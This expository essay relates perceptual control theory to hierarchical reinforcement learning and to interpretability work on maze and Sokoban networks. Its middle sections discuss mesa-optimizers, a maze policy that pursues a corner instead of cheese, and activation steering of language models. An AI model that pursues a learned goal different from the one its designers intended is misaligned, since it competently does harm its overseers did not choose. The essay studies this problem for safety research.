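Powers contrasted reorganization, in which errors cause behaviour to change, with reinforcement, in which good results cause it to persist. The contrast is slight if the reward is the negative of the error, and some forms of reinforcement learning use almost exactly that reward. These methods train two policies (mappings from observations to actions). The upper policy chooses a target, and the lower one learns to reach it.

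Dayan and Hinton's *Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (1993) described an early learned hierarchy. It divided a maze into quarters, each quarter into quarters, and so on, with a "manager" for each region. A manager could order the one below it to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within its current region. Each manager earned a reward for obeying its order, even if the order was a mistake. Lower managers could therefore become competent before the upper ones had learned where to send them.

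In a maze of 32 by 32 squares, this system was slower than ordinary Q-learning at first, because it wasted many moves on impossible orders. Later it learned much faster. It did so again after Dayan and Hinton moved the goal, because it had already learned to cross each region in any direction, including directions that the first goal never required.

The orders resemble reference values because they specify a result and leave the means to the level below. Later methods come closer still. In HIRO, which *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced, the upper policy picks a new target state every few steps, such as a position for a simulated four-legged robot. *SHIRO* (2022) gives the lower policy's reward as

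reward = −|s + g − s′|

where s is the state before the action, s′ is the state after it, and g is the change that the upper policy requested. Suppose the robot is 3 metres along a corridor and the request is +4, so the target is 7. If the robot moves to 4, its reward is −3 and the request becomes +3. The request is now the same as the error in a control loop with a reference of 7, and the reward is the size of that error with a minus sign.

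The lower policy isn't quite a PCT loop, though. It learns to maximise its total reward over time, so it can accept a larger error now for a smaller one later. The upper policy differs more. In PCT, a higher loop sets a reference in proportion to its own error, but HIRO's upper policy picks the target it has learned to associate with the most task reward.

HIRO learned its control loops through training, but its designers chose the perceptual variable for those loops to control, as people had for the Atari agent. *Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes HIRO's position targets as "a type of oracle" and reports much worse performance when the robot received images. *Sub-policy Adaptation for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also reports that HIRO performed poorly without the robot's true location.

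### Why hierarchy helps

In *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?*, Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019) studied tasks in which a simulated four-legged robot had to walk round a U-shaped corridor, push a block out of its way, or push a block to a target. Hierarchical methods could learn these tasks, while ordinary single policies made almost no progress. The researchers asked why, since a single policy that chooses every action and sees the full state of the world can in principle do anything a two-level system can.

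Nachum and colleagues then trained a single policy partly on the experience of a hierarchical agent. The single policy did about as well as the hierarchy on three of the four tasks and slightly worse on the fourth, as long as its training counted rewards over several steps at a time. It could represent the solution, but it had not been finding the useful experience by itself.

Nachum and colleagues also tried exploring without a hierarchy. One method alternated between a policy that pursued the task and another that walked to random places. The other alternated among five policies that all pursued the task. Each method matched the hierarchy on three of the four tasks. They concluded that most of the hierarchy's benefit came from better exploration. A robot that heads for a distant point for ten steps explores more of its surroundings than one that moves its joints at random. They cautioned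 that they had tested only a few designs and had not measured how well skills transfer to new tasks.

Matthews, Kanervisto and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Behaviour Spaces*, also attributed the benefits of their method to exploration rather than long-term reasoning, in the complex dungeon game NetHack. But *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (2025) argues that hierarchy also makes the policy easier to learn. The right first move towards a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole environment, while the right move towards a nearby target usually depends only on what is close.

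Measurements in *H-JEPA* (2026) illustrate this, although they come from a planner with a world model. The measure is 1 if the estimated distance to a target falls at every step. It was between 0.89 and 1 for intermediate targets, but only between 0.48 and 0.75 for the final goal, because the distance to that goal sometimes stalled or rose even along an expert's route. An agent that only reduces its current error can therefore follow intermediate targets much more reliably, as the agent on the grid did when several loops in turn guided it around the wall.

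The benefit doesn't always require two levels in the finished system. *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026) cites a method that gives a single policy the same advantages during training, with no separate network to generate targets. *Q-Shaped Options for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a poor choice of high-level actions undermines the whole hierarchy. These findings give PCT some support, because layers make complex behaviour easier to acquire, but they give less support to the idea that an agent must still use layers once it has learned the behaviour.

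### Controllers inside a sequence model

The upper level can send codes for kinds of movement instead of positions. Merel and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid whose lower network first learned to follow recorded human movements. A higher network then learned new tasks by sending these codes to the lower one. Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) found usable codes inside a network that nobody had trained to have two levels (*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*).

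They began with a sequence model, a network that predicts the next item in a sequence, as a language model predicts the next word. They trained it to predict the next action of expert agents that visited coloured squares in a certain order. Some agents moved around a 7-by-7 grid. Others were simulated four-legged "ants", which had to control eight joints to walk. The data didn't include which square an agent was heading for.

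Even so, the model's internal activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next, contained information about the current target. For each target, Kobayashi and colleagues trained a small controller that altered the activations halfway through the model by a fixed rule. When they switched on the controllers in the right order, the model usually completed longer sequences than any in its training data.

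They then trained a higher-order network, the metacontroller, to find such controllers without being told the targets. At each step it proposes a code for a controller, and a switch β between 0 and 1 determines whether to use it:

new code = β × proposed code + (1 − β) × old code

If β is 0, the old code stays in use, and if β is 1, the proposed code replaces it. During this training the metacontroller received the whole sequence, including what the agent did next, but the switch used only the past. The switch learned to stay near 0 and jump to 1 almost exactly when the agent changed targets. This worked only when the original model stayed fixed. If both networks trained together, the switch typically jumped once at the start and never again.

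Finally, a new policy learned to choose the codes by reinforcement learning. The ants had trained on sequences of three colours and now had to visit four. The grid sequences grew from six squares to twelve. A wrong colour ended the attempt, and the only reward was for completing the whole sequence. The original model had about one chance in a million of succeeding by randomly varying its individual actions.

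Ordinary reinforcement learning therefore had almost nothing to learn from, and it did not succeed within a million attempts even though it started from the same trained model. An earlier hierarchical method, CompILE, also failed. The policy that chose codes reached a high success rate on both tasks.

Exploration explains only part of this difference. A version that had to choose a new code at every step also succeeded comparatively often at the start, but it did not improve. When a code lasts until the agent reaches its target, the policy makes only a few choices per attempt, so it can more easily learn which ones led to the reward. Nachum and colleagues had found little benefit of this kind beyond what a single policy could get by counting rewards over several steps.

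### Feedback loops or timed programs

A code that lasts for many steps could either start a fixed series of movements, as in the planned-output model of tracking, or act as a reference value while the model keeps responding to what it observes.

The evidence favours the second, because the model receives a new observation before each action, and the squares and walls are in different places each time, so a fixed series of movements would usually miss. The switch also depends on the model's current activations, so a code can end when the ant arrives instead of after a set time.

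In a more direct test, Kobayashi and colleagues took codes that had been active when an ant reached a certain colour and inserted them in the middle of other journeys. Sometimes the ant turned round and headed for the new target. Inserting the codes raised the rate at which ants reached the chosen colour from 23 to 36 per cent. For a pair of colours that never followed each other in training, the rate rose from 10 to 24 per cent. The codes redirect the ant far less reliably than a new reference value redirects the robot arm.

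These experiments changed the target. Powers's test would instead hold the "go to blue" code constant, push the ant sideways and see whether it corrected its course. Even if it did, the correction might not come from anything like a comparator. The controller applies a fixed rule to the activations, and nobody has found a signal in the model that represents the distance still to go.

The sequence model learned to get round walls by imitating the routes of experts that had help finding the shortest path. The grid experts followed shortest paths that a program had calculated in advance, much like the numbered squares around the U-shaped wall. The ant experts learned with a hint about which way the shortest path went. The sequence model itself never saw the calculations or the hints.

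The policy that chooses the codes may be closer to a program. Training used a single order of colours in each environment, so the policy could succeed by memorising that order and leaving the timing to the switch. One could test whether it does more by moving the ant back to an earlier stage of the course, or changing the required order, and checking whether the policy chooses a suitable code or just the next one in the memorised sequence.

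## A maze-solving network and what counts as its goal

AI safety researchers have argued since 2019 about when a trained network has a goal of its own. The question matters because a network can do well in training and then competently pursue something its designers never intended. Much of the argument is about whether a goal requires search or only something like a reference value.

### Optimizers and controllers

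*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines a system as an optimizer only if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. The definition depends on how the system works, not on what it achieves. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't optimizing for that, because the person who designed it did the searching.

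Training is also a search through possible settings of a network's weights. If training produces a network that itself searches, Hubinger and colleagues call the network a mesa-optimizer and the objective it uses its mesa-objective. This objective can differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things, and we can't tell which from its behaviour until it meets a blue door and a red object that isn't a door.

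They also define a system's behavioural objective as the objective an observer would infer from its behaviour. Even a bottle cap has one, though it is only to behave like a bottle cap.

Under this definition, the three loops that solve the Tower of Hanoi are not an optimizer, because they never compare moves. The researcher Abram Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* (2019) that the definition leaves out some powerful ways of reaching goals. He distinguished two kinds of optimization: selection, in which a process can try many options and only its final choice counts, and control, in which a system takes a single path through the world and every step counts. The table gives his main examples.

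| System | What it aims at | How it gets there |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A temperature, usually stored as a setting | Corrects departures from the setting |
| Plant | No target that anyone can point to inside it | Works like a very complex thermostat |
| Guided missile | The location of its target | Tracks the target with a simple world model and probably steers by formula |
| Chess program | Winning the game | Searches through many possible moves before making one |

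The chess program is a controller because it plays only one real game, but it chooses each move by selection. Demski thought that putting search inside a controller was the best way known to make a powerful controller. He also thought that systems begin to resemble agents before they reach that stage.

In a later post, *Gradations of Inner Alignment Obstacles*, he used "mesa-searcher" for a learned system that searches, and the broader term "mesa-controller" for any learned system that steers effectively towards an objective, with or without search. He doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between systems that search and systems that don't. To find the lowest point of a curve, for example, a program could try a thousand values, home in on the answer in a few steps, solve an equation, or look up a stored answer. The two middle methods are hard to classify, while the first is obviously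 search and the last obviously isn't.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo replied that "mesa-controller" would cover any highly competent policy. Demski then proposed excluding systems that are completely short-sighted, such as one that only answers the current question, but he had no exact definition of short-sightedness.

Demski argued that a controller and a searcher are equally worrying if they are equally effective at pursuing a bad objective. But he tentatively thought that a controller without search was more likely to behave incoherently in new situations. A searcher applies the same objective everywhere, so its mistakes all push in the same direction, whereas a collection of learned corrections might go wrong in a different way each time. The missile is a counterexample, since it would pursue the wrong target quite consistently without searching. Hubinger and colleagues were also unsure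 whether coherent objectives require search.

### Cheese or the corner

Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained a network that is a good test case. It moves a mouse through randomly generated mazes towards a piece of cheese. At each step the network receives a picture of the whole maze and assigns a probability to moving in each of the four directions and to staying put. It has 3.5 million parameters but no memory, so it chooses every move from the current picture alone.

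During training, the cheese was always somewhere in the 5-by-5 block of squares at the top right. The network received its reward when the mouse reached the cheese, which also ended the game. Training lasted 200 million steps and used 100,000 mazes.

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied what the network did when the cheese was away from the top-right corner. The mouse sometimes went to the cheese, sometimes towards the corner, and in a few mazes to neither. The researchers concentrated on 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split at a fork. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of these.

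Three distances predicted with 82.4 per cent accuracy whether the mouse would reach the cheese. It was more likely to do so when the cheese was near the corner, when the path from the fork to the cheese was short, and when the straight-line distance between the fork and the cheese was short.

The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese is the most surprising of the three, because it would not affect an agent that only minimized steps. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing the cheese nearby activates the pursuit of it. The evidence for this is fairly weak, since leaving that distance out reduces the accuracy only to 81.7 per cent, and its effect was zero or reversed in 4 of 13 networks trained with different cheese regions. The distance from the cheese to the corner matters much more, since accuracy falls to 75.9 per cent without it. The blog post that first reported the work,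 also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, shows that the mouse makes a four-square detour for cheese in one maze but does not make a two-square detour in another, where the cheese is further from the corner.

The network seems to have learned at least two tendencies, to head up and to the right and to approach cheese that is close enough. Together they worked in training, because heading up and to the right always brought the mouse near the cheese. Going only to the corner would often have missed the cheese, which could be in any of 25 squares. Burridge's juggling robot used a similar arrangement, with each controller in charge of its own region, but his team had checked that the regions fitted together.

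### Moving the cheese inside the network

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid that roughly maps the picture. Mini and colleagues watched these channels while moving the cheese and found 11 that had positive values where the cheese was.

To check what these channels do, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels with those from another maze. If the channels carry only the location of the cheese, the replacement should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. Across 200 mazes, the replacement changed the most likely move at the fork in 11 per cent of cases when the cheese was in the same place, and in 40 per cent when it was somewhere else. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly through the cheese's location, but they also carry some other information.

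The contrast is weaker over the whole maze. Averaged across all squares, replacing the channels changed the move probabilities by 0.88 per cent with the cheese in the same place and 1.26 per cent with it in a random place. Replacing eleven other channels, chosen at random, changed them by 0.60 and 0.54 per cent. Mini and colleagues had expected a larger difference, though big changes at a few forks can have little effect on an average over every square.

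They then edited the channels directly. When they set just one of the layer's 32,768 values, in channel 55, to +5.5, the mouse often went to the corresponding place in the maze.

To measure the effect, they removed the cheese and calculated how likely the mouse was to make each correct move on the direct path to a chosen square. They took the geometric mean of these probabilities so that long paths would not score lower just for being long. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. These figures are per move. If every move had a probability of 0.647, the mouse would complete a ten-move path without a mistake only about 1 time in 80. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network also uses information about the cheese from outside these channels. The mouse was hardest to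 steer to squares far from the route to the corner.

In another experiment, Mini and colleagues recorded the network's activations with the mouse at its starting square, once with the cheese in the maze and once without. They called the difference the "cheese vector" and subtracted it from the activations at every later step. Across 100 mazes, this greatly reduced the probability that the mouse would turn towards the cheese at the fork. The vector also worked in other mazes if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Adding the vector instead had no effect on the mouse's choice.

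### Perception or reference value

A commenter on the original post asked why it described channel 55 as part of the network's motivation when the channel could simply encode a belief about where the cheese is. The authors replied that a motivation has to be made of parts that are not themselves motivations. By "cheese-seeking motivation" they meant the part of the computation that draws the mouse to a place, normally the cheese's location. On this definition, changing where the network locates the cheese counts as changing its motivation.

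PCT makes the question more precise because a control loop treats perceptions and reference values differently. The next table shows how a good loop responds to a lasting change in each of its parts.

| What changes | How a good loop responds |
|---|---|
| The controlled variable, such as a car's speed on a hill | It cancels most of the change |
| The output, such as an engine that pushes less than it should | It cancels most of the change |
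| The perceptual signal, such as a speedometer that reads 2 too high | It holds the false reading near the reference, so the car goes 2 too slowly |
| The reference value | It brings the car to the new speed |

The mouse follows the edit to channel 55 instead of cancelling it, as in the last two rows, but we can't tell from behaviour alone which row applies. A loop's output is G(r − p), so lowering the reference by 2 has the same effect as raising the perceptual signal by 2. To distinguish them, we have to disturb the thing the signal might represent and see whether the signal changes, as with the neurons that track an animal's head position.

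Channel 55 changes when someone moves the cheese, so by this standard it is a perception of the cheese. It could still set the reference for where the mouse should be in a lower loop, as the sight of the helicopter sets the reference for the soldier's arm.

The best test is a maze where the mouse passes the cheese and heads for the corner. There, the channel should mark the corner if it specifies the mouse's destination, but the cheese if it only represents where the cheese is. Existing results favour the second interpretation. The mouse sometimes ignored the edited location, just as it sometimes ignores real cheese, so marking a place in the channel is not enough to make it the destination. Subtracting the cheese vector often had the same effect on behaviour as hiding the cheese, though not in every maze. Adding the vector did nothing, which makes sense if the network can already detect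 the cheese.

None of the 11 channels has to contain the reference value. If the network controls the distance between mouse and cheese, its reference is zero, and that value might exist only in how the weights connect the channels to the moves. The hunger neurons that Byrnes described can likewise act as though they had a set point without any neuron representing it. Showing that the network has a comparator would require finding a signal that depends on the positions of both mouse and cheese and shrinks as the mouse approaches the cheese. According to the post, it was not yet clear how the rest of the network used the channels.

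These experiments also don't show whether the network is a mesa-optimizer. It gets through winding mazes, which an agent that only reduced its straight-line distance from the cheese could not do. Something between the channels and the moves must therefore supply the equivalent of path distance. It might be a search spread over the later layers, like the planning that *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) found in a Sokoban network, or a set of learned patterns for recognising dead ends.

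The distinction affects how useful such edits will be. Another commenter doubted that people could control a more capable agent by editing its beliefs, because an agent that makes complicated plans could respond to a changed belief in many ways. A missile that steers by formula would turn towards the new target location.

### How to test a policy for controlled variables

Powers's test for the controlled variable works on a policy almost unchanged. A convenient way to score the result is

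compensation = 1 − (actual change ÷ change expected without any response)

A score of 0 means the policy did nothing to oppose the disturbance, and 1 means it cancelled the disturbance completely. For the driver on the hill, the slope changed by 10 units and the speed by 0.1, so the score is 0.99.

To test the maze network, we could pick up the mouse on its way to the cheese and put it down three squares back. A policy replaying a fixed list of moves would finish in the wrong place, while one that controls its distance from the cheese would still get there but take longer. We could then move the cheese without changing the maze or the mouse's position. The mouse should change course if it is pursuing the cheese and carry on if it is pursuing the corner.

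Part of this experiment has already been done. Mini and colleagues calculated the network's preferred move at every square of many mazes. Because the network has no memory, the resulting maps show what it would do after any displacement. The mouse typically goes to the cheese from nearby squares and towards the top right from the others. The network would therefore correct a small push near the cheese, but a larger one could change which goal the mouse pursues. A compensation score for this network would mean little without the size and location of the push.

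The experimenter can also disturb a quantity inside the network, but the table of loop responses shows why the results need careful interpretation. If the network follows an edit, as the mouse followed the false cheese, it may still be controlling something, because a control loop can't correct a false perception unless another sensor contradicts it. If the network cancels the effect of an edit, it must be sensing something that the edit disturbed.

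### Networks that correct disturbances

Some recent experiments come close to Powers's test, though none carries out every step. In *Spiking Neural Networks for Continuous Control via End-to-End Model-Based Learning* (2025), a trained network controlled a simulated arm, and the target jumped to a new place whenever the arm reached it. The arm typically reached the new target within a few control cycles, and did so several times in a 200-step episode, with no change to the network's weights. This rules out a memorised trajectory, much as the erratic target did for Bourbon and Powers. Because the experiment moved the target and not the arm, it is a better test of whether the network can follow a changing goal than of whether it can resist a push.

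*CERNet* (2025) describes a robot that was physically pushed between steps 40 and 45 while drawing the letter p. The difference between what its network predicted and what it sensed rose sharply, and once the push ended, the pen gradually returned to its original path. The network's designers had built in the comparator that computes this difference, so the experiment confirms that such a comparator works but doesn't show that training would produce one.

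In *Anatomy of a Closed-Loop Collapse* (2026), researchers added a constant vertical offset to every command that a policy sent to a robot. At successively larger offsets, one version of the policy succeeded in 22, 22, 14, 3 and 0 of 36 attempts. An ordinary control loop would produce a similar pattern even though it compensates for the offset, so these failures don't show that the policy couldn't compensate. If an offset b is added to the handle's speed in the tracking model, the cursor settles at a distance of b/k from the target, where the correction balances the offset. A robot with this kind of loop would succeed until b/k exceeded its task's margin for error, and then fail. To measure compensation, the researchers would have to compare the hand's final distance from its correct position with how far it would have drifted without feedback.

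The most detailed results come from language models. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) disturbed the activations of five models as the models answered 38 questions. At every word, they added a direction associated with an unrelated topic. In one example, they asked Llama-3.3-70B to explain probability while steering it towards body positions. It began describing standing, sitting and lying down, then wrote that it had made a mistake and tried again. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75. The disturbance continued throughout, and the improved answer included a stray reference to optics.

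Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 7.4 per cent of its disturbed answers, and in 3.8 per cent the final attempt was better than the first. The four smaller models improved their answers this way less than 1 per cent of the time. No model restarted in the 7,892 undisturbed trials. An instruction to stop and get back on track after noticing a digression raised the larger model's restart rate to 31.7 per cent.

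If relevance to the question is the controlled variable, these models control it poorly, at least by this measure. The researchers counted only explicit restarts, so they would have missed a model that drifted back to the subject without comment. Correction also worked only at moderate steering strengths, since weak steering hardly affected the answers and strong steering made them incoherent.

McKenzie and colleagues also tested how the model detects that its answer has gone off topic. They gave it the beginning of an off-topic answer, as though it had written the words itself, but left its activations alone. It restarted in 7 to 13.5 per cent of cases, and when it did, it improved its answer about 95 per cent of the time. When they disturbed its activations as well, it restarted in only 2 to 3 per cent of cases and improved its answer about half the time. The model therefore seems to detect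 the problem mainly by reading its own text, which still forms a feedback loop, while the disturbance makes the problem harder to detect and correct.

Under the same steering, answers improved about twice as much after the model's own corrections as after on-topic passages of the same length, so the model's reading of its own text doesn't fully explain what follows a correction. The researchers also found 26 internal features whose removal reduced restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 per cent; removing random features did not have this effect. The 26 features were 4.4 times as active in off-topic passages as in ordinary answers, and their activity fell once a correction had begun, which is roughly how an error signal should behave. But only about half of them were more active for off-topic text in the comparison used to find them, and some seem to concern the structure of the text, so it would be premature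 to call the set a comparator.

When the researchers trained a smaller model on examples of self-correction, it learned to restart more often but was no more likely to improve.

### Goals that apply only nearby

If trained networks have goals in the form of reference values, a network doesn't need a single objective that ranks every possible state of the world. It can have several loops, each controlling something it can perceive in certain situations, and higher loops can change the reference values of lower ones. The maze network fits the description of several loops fairly well, but nobody has shown that it has higher ones.

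In PCT terms, a network can have the wrong goal because its perceptual function measures the wrong quantity. When Langosco's team always put the cheese in the top-right square during training, the network learned to go to that square and not to the cheese. Its reference value of zero distance was fine, but its perceptual function measured the distance to the square. Similarly, if an agent pursues red objects instead of doors, improving its control would only make it better at reaching red objects. To correct the goal, training has to include cases where the two differ, such as blue doors.

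In *On Goal-Models*, a post from February 2026, Richard Ngo makes a related suggestion, that an intelligent agent represents its goals with a model of how it wants the world to be, of the same kind as its model of how the world is. He contrasts these goal-models, which he calls local but deep, with utility functions, which score every possible state of the world and which he calls global but shallow. For example, an architect may have a detailed idea of the ideal cathedral and always know what would bring the building closer to it, but be unable to say how much better one flawed cathedral is than another.

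Ngo connects this to Demski's idea of control, which he thinks works best near a goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course by making corrections, but a school student who hopes to run a company someday is too far from that goal to rely on corrections and has to choose between plans. This suggests that selection sets the direction and control makes the corrections along the way. But Ngo says that people select plans that fit their ideas of who they are. They keep adjusting their lives to preserve an identity, such as being successful or good, so the outermost process may be control.

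Ngo drew on predictive processing, the family of theories that includes active inference, but his account closely resembles Powers's top level, where a person maintains a system concept. He also faces the same problem of explaining where the highest references come from. When a commenter asked where identities come from, Ngo answered that new ones have to fit with older ones, and that the earliest depend on what the brain's chemistry rewarded. Powers had similarly traced the highest goals to inherited bodily needs.

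The proposal is still rough, as Ngo says. Even if an identity supplies the criteria, the student still has to come up with plans and predict where they lead, so a control loop at the top still needs search beneath it. The proposal would also be hard to test, for the same reason that it is hard to test whether Lenin was controlling for communism.

### Whether goals can be measured

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can objectively measure how goal-directed a system is. One measure they criticise, by Matt MacDermott and colleagues, rates a system by how well we can predict its behaviour by assuming that it maximises a particular quantity. In a maze without cheese, every route is equally good for a mouse that wants cheese, so the measure gives every mouse a score of zero, including one that would run to cheese if there were any.

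They also imagine replacing the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. A mouse looking for the black hole then behaves the same as one wandering at random.

Powers's test handles both cases. We can put cheese in the maze and see what the mouse does. The black hole keeps the outcome constant, but the mouse's actions don't contribute to that. The test requires us to find the action that cancels the disturbance.

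Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, anything yellow, or just something to eat. A suitable disturbance, such as painting the cheese blue, can distinguish any two of these. But we can only test the possibilities we have thought of, and there is always a more specific description that fits everything observed so far. Tracking researchers, for example, worked with distance for decades before Marken tested angle.

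Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that we can find goals by looking inside a system, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is a fair reason for caution about reading goals from raw weights, but it has little bearing on the maze experiments. Mini and colleagues examined one network's activations while moving the cheese, and then checked their interpretation by editing those activations.

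Rajcic and Søgaard are right that no experiment can identify the one true description of a system's goal, but not every measurement of goal pursuit depends on the observer. Once people choose which quantity to disturb, how much of the disturbance the system cancels is a fact about the system and its surroundings. A compensation score is like a measurement of how strongly a material resists bending, which also depends on where and how hard someone pushes.

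They propose putting AI systems in realistic simulations and observing how their behaviour persists or changes under different constraints, without first deciding what the systems' goals are. This could reveal candidates that nobody would have thought to test. The experimenters would still need to disturb each candidate separately to find out whether the system was keeping it steady or it just happened to stay the same.

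## A Sokoban network that learned to plan

The maze experiments did not show whether the network searches for its route. Researchers have learned much more about a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked targets in a small warehouse. The network's designers gave it no planner and no model of the game, but it learned to work out paths for the boxes before moving them.

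### Why correcting mistakes isn't enough

A Sokoban player moves one square at a time and pushes any box in the way if the square behind the box is free. The player can't pull boxes.

Suppose a target lies two squares below a long, straight wall, and the player pushes a box one square too far, up against the wall. The error is only one square, but to push the box back down, the player would have to stand inside the wall. The box can now only slide along the wall, so it will never reach the target. The driver on the hilly road, by contrast, can overshoot the right speed and then settle back to it.

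Other mistakes are harder to notice. A box on its nearest target may block the only corridor to another target, and nothing looks wrong until the player needs that corridor many moves later. A loop that reduced the distance between boxes and targets would register this mistake as progress.

### A network that benefits from waiting

Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained networks to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning, in which the networks learned from rewards without a built-in model for trying out moves. Each level had four boxes on a 10-by-10 grid. A network gained 10 points for finishing a level and 1 for each box it put on a target. It lost 1 point for taking a box off a target and a small amount for every step.

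The best all-round design has three layers, each with 32 channels, which are grids of numbers that line up with the board. Each update changes a number based mainly on the numbers in its own square and the eight squares around it. The network runs through its three layers three times before every move and carries the results over to the next move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99 per cent of ordinary test levels.

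Guez and colleagues then made the trained agent stand still for up to ten steps at the start of each level. On medium-difficulty levels, this improved its performance by about 5 per cent. The board didn't change while the agent waited, so a controller that responded only to the current board would have gained nothing. The network must have been using the time to calculate something internally, though this experiment couldn't show what.

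A similar network, trained by Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) for *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, learned to give itself extra time to plan. The agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, although it lost 0.1 points for every step. Most circles began in the first five steps of a level, and about three-quarters of these early circles disappeared when the researchers made the agent wait for six steps first. When they replaced a circle with the same number of waiting steps, the agent usually went on to make the same moves as before. In levels that it could solve only with extra time, the agent pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

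### Reading and editing the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans inside a network of the same design. They required evidence that the network forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

The researchers began with probes, simple classifiers that read a particular fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. Another did the same for the agent's own movements. The predictions formed connected paths across the board, usually from boxes to targets. These paths became more accurate while the agent waited. In some levels, the predictions first traced an obvious route that turned out to be blocked, then changed to a longer one.

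A probe can pick up information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also edited the plans. They built 200 levels in which the agent could take a short or a long route to the boxes, and 200 in which it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. They altered the network's activations to mark the short route as unused and point the first step along the long one.

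When the researchers edited the last layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8 per cent of attempts in the first set and 80.6 per cent in the second. Random edits of similar size succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 per cent of attempts, respectively. The plans therefore affect what the agent does, although edits to the first layer changed box routes only 56.2 per cent of the time.

### How the network builds a path

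Taufeeque and colleagues later found that they could read the plan without probes, because individual channels, which they call path channels, represent it directly. A "right" channel, for example, has a high value on each square from which the agent will push a box to the right. Some path channels cover roughly the next ten moves and others cover later ones, so the network can store two different pushes planned for the same square at different times.

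The next table shows a simplified example of how a path forms. A box at A has to reach a target at F, and an arrow marks a high value in the "right" channel.

| | A (box) | B | C | D | E | F (target) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | → | | | | → | |
| After one update | → | → | | → | → | |
| After two updates | → | → | → | → | → | |

The network starts a path at both ends. Its weights then extend the path forwards from the box and backwards from the target until the two parts meet. Other weights let a path turn, but they are weaker, so paths tend to go straight until something stops them.

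If C were a wall, the network would put a negative value there. The weights that extend a path also spread negative values along it, so the arrows on either side of the wall would fade, and a path in another direction could replace them. When two paths compete for the same square, the channels for different directions suppress each other, and the strongest one wins.

In one large level, the path growing back from the target reached a junction and continued straight into a dead end. The negative value at the wall then spread back towards the junction, and the other branch grew until it met the path from the box. When the researchers made the values at the wall positive, the network drew its path straight through the wall.

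They tested the path channels in two other ways. First, they repeatedly erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, leaving only what the network could recalculate from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the number of levels solved by 57.6 per cent, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5 per cent. Second, they edited the channels for box and agent movements to make the agent choose a different move, and succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time. They also found the same kinds of channels and connections in four other networks they had trained separately.

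The account doesn't explain how the network decides when to leave one box and work on another, or why a small change to an obstacle sometimes alters the plan for no apparent reason.

### Whether this is search

In 2024 the researchers tentatively concluded that the network does not search. They couldn't find any representation of how good each plan was, and the waiting time a level required didn't match the number of positions a standard search algorithm would examine. They changed their minds after studying the path channels. *Reverse-engineering a neural network that plans*, a talk by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues at the 2026 ICLR conference, presents the network as a concrete example of a mesa-optimizer.

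The network represents competing plans but chooses between them crudely. The researchers gave it two unfinished paths from a box to a target, each missing two squares. One path was 13 squares long and the other 7, and the network chose the longer one. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. It seems to choose whichever path connects first, or whichever connects more strongly if both connect at the same time, without comparing their lengths, even though it lost points for every step in training. It usually finds short routes anyway because they take fewer updates to complete.

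The network's method can still count as search. When we filled in the path distances around the U-shaped wall by spreading outward from the goal, we didn't compare the lengths of complete routes either. That method finds the shortest route because it spreads one square at a time, and a half-finished long route would mislead it too. The Sokoban network uses a rougher version of the same method, starting from both ends.

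The process is also a series of local corrections on an internal map, made mostly by squares responding to their neighbours. The negative value at a wall acts much like an error signal. But the network corrects its plan before it pushes the box, whereas the loops in the tracking and robot experiments correct errors that have already occurred.

Powers's imagination connection would let an agent imagine walking through a wall. The Sokoban network made the same mistake when the researchers reversed the negative values at the wall. The negative values and the weights that extend paths supply the part of a world model that the imagination connection lacks. The theorem about flexible agents doesn't require the network to have this model, because the network pursues only one kind of goal, but training produced the model anyway.

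The evidence for an explicit objective is weaker than the evidence for search. The goal of joining boxes to targets may exist only in the weights that start paths at targets, as the maze network's reference value may exist only in its weights. One could test this by editing the channels that mark targets. If the network then built a path to an empty square, it would at least represent the destination separately from the route.

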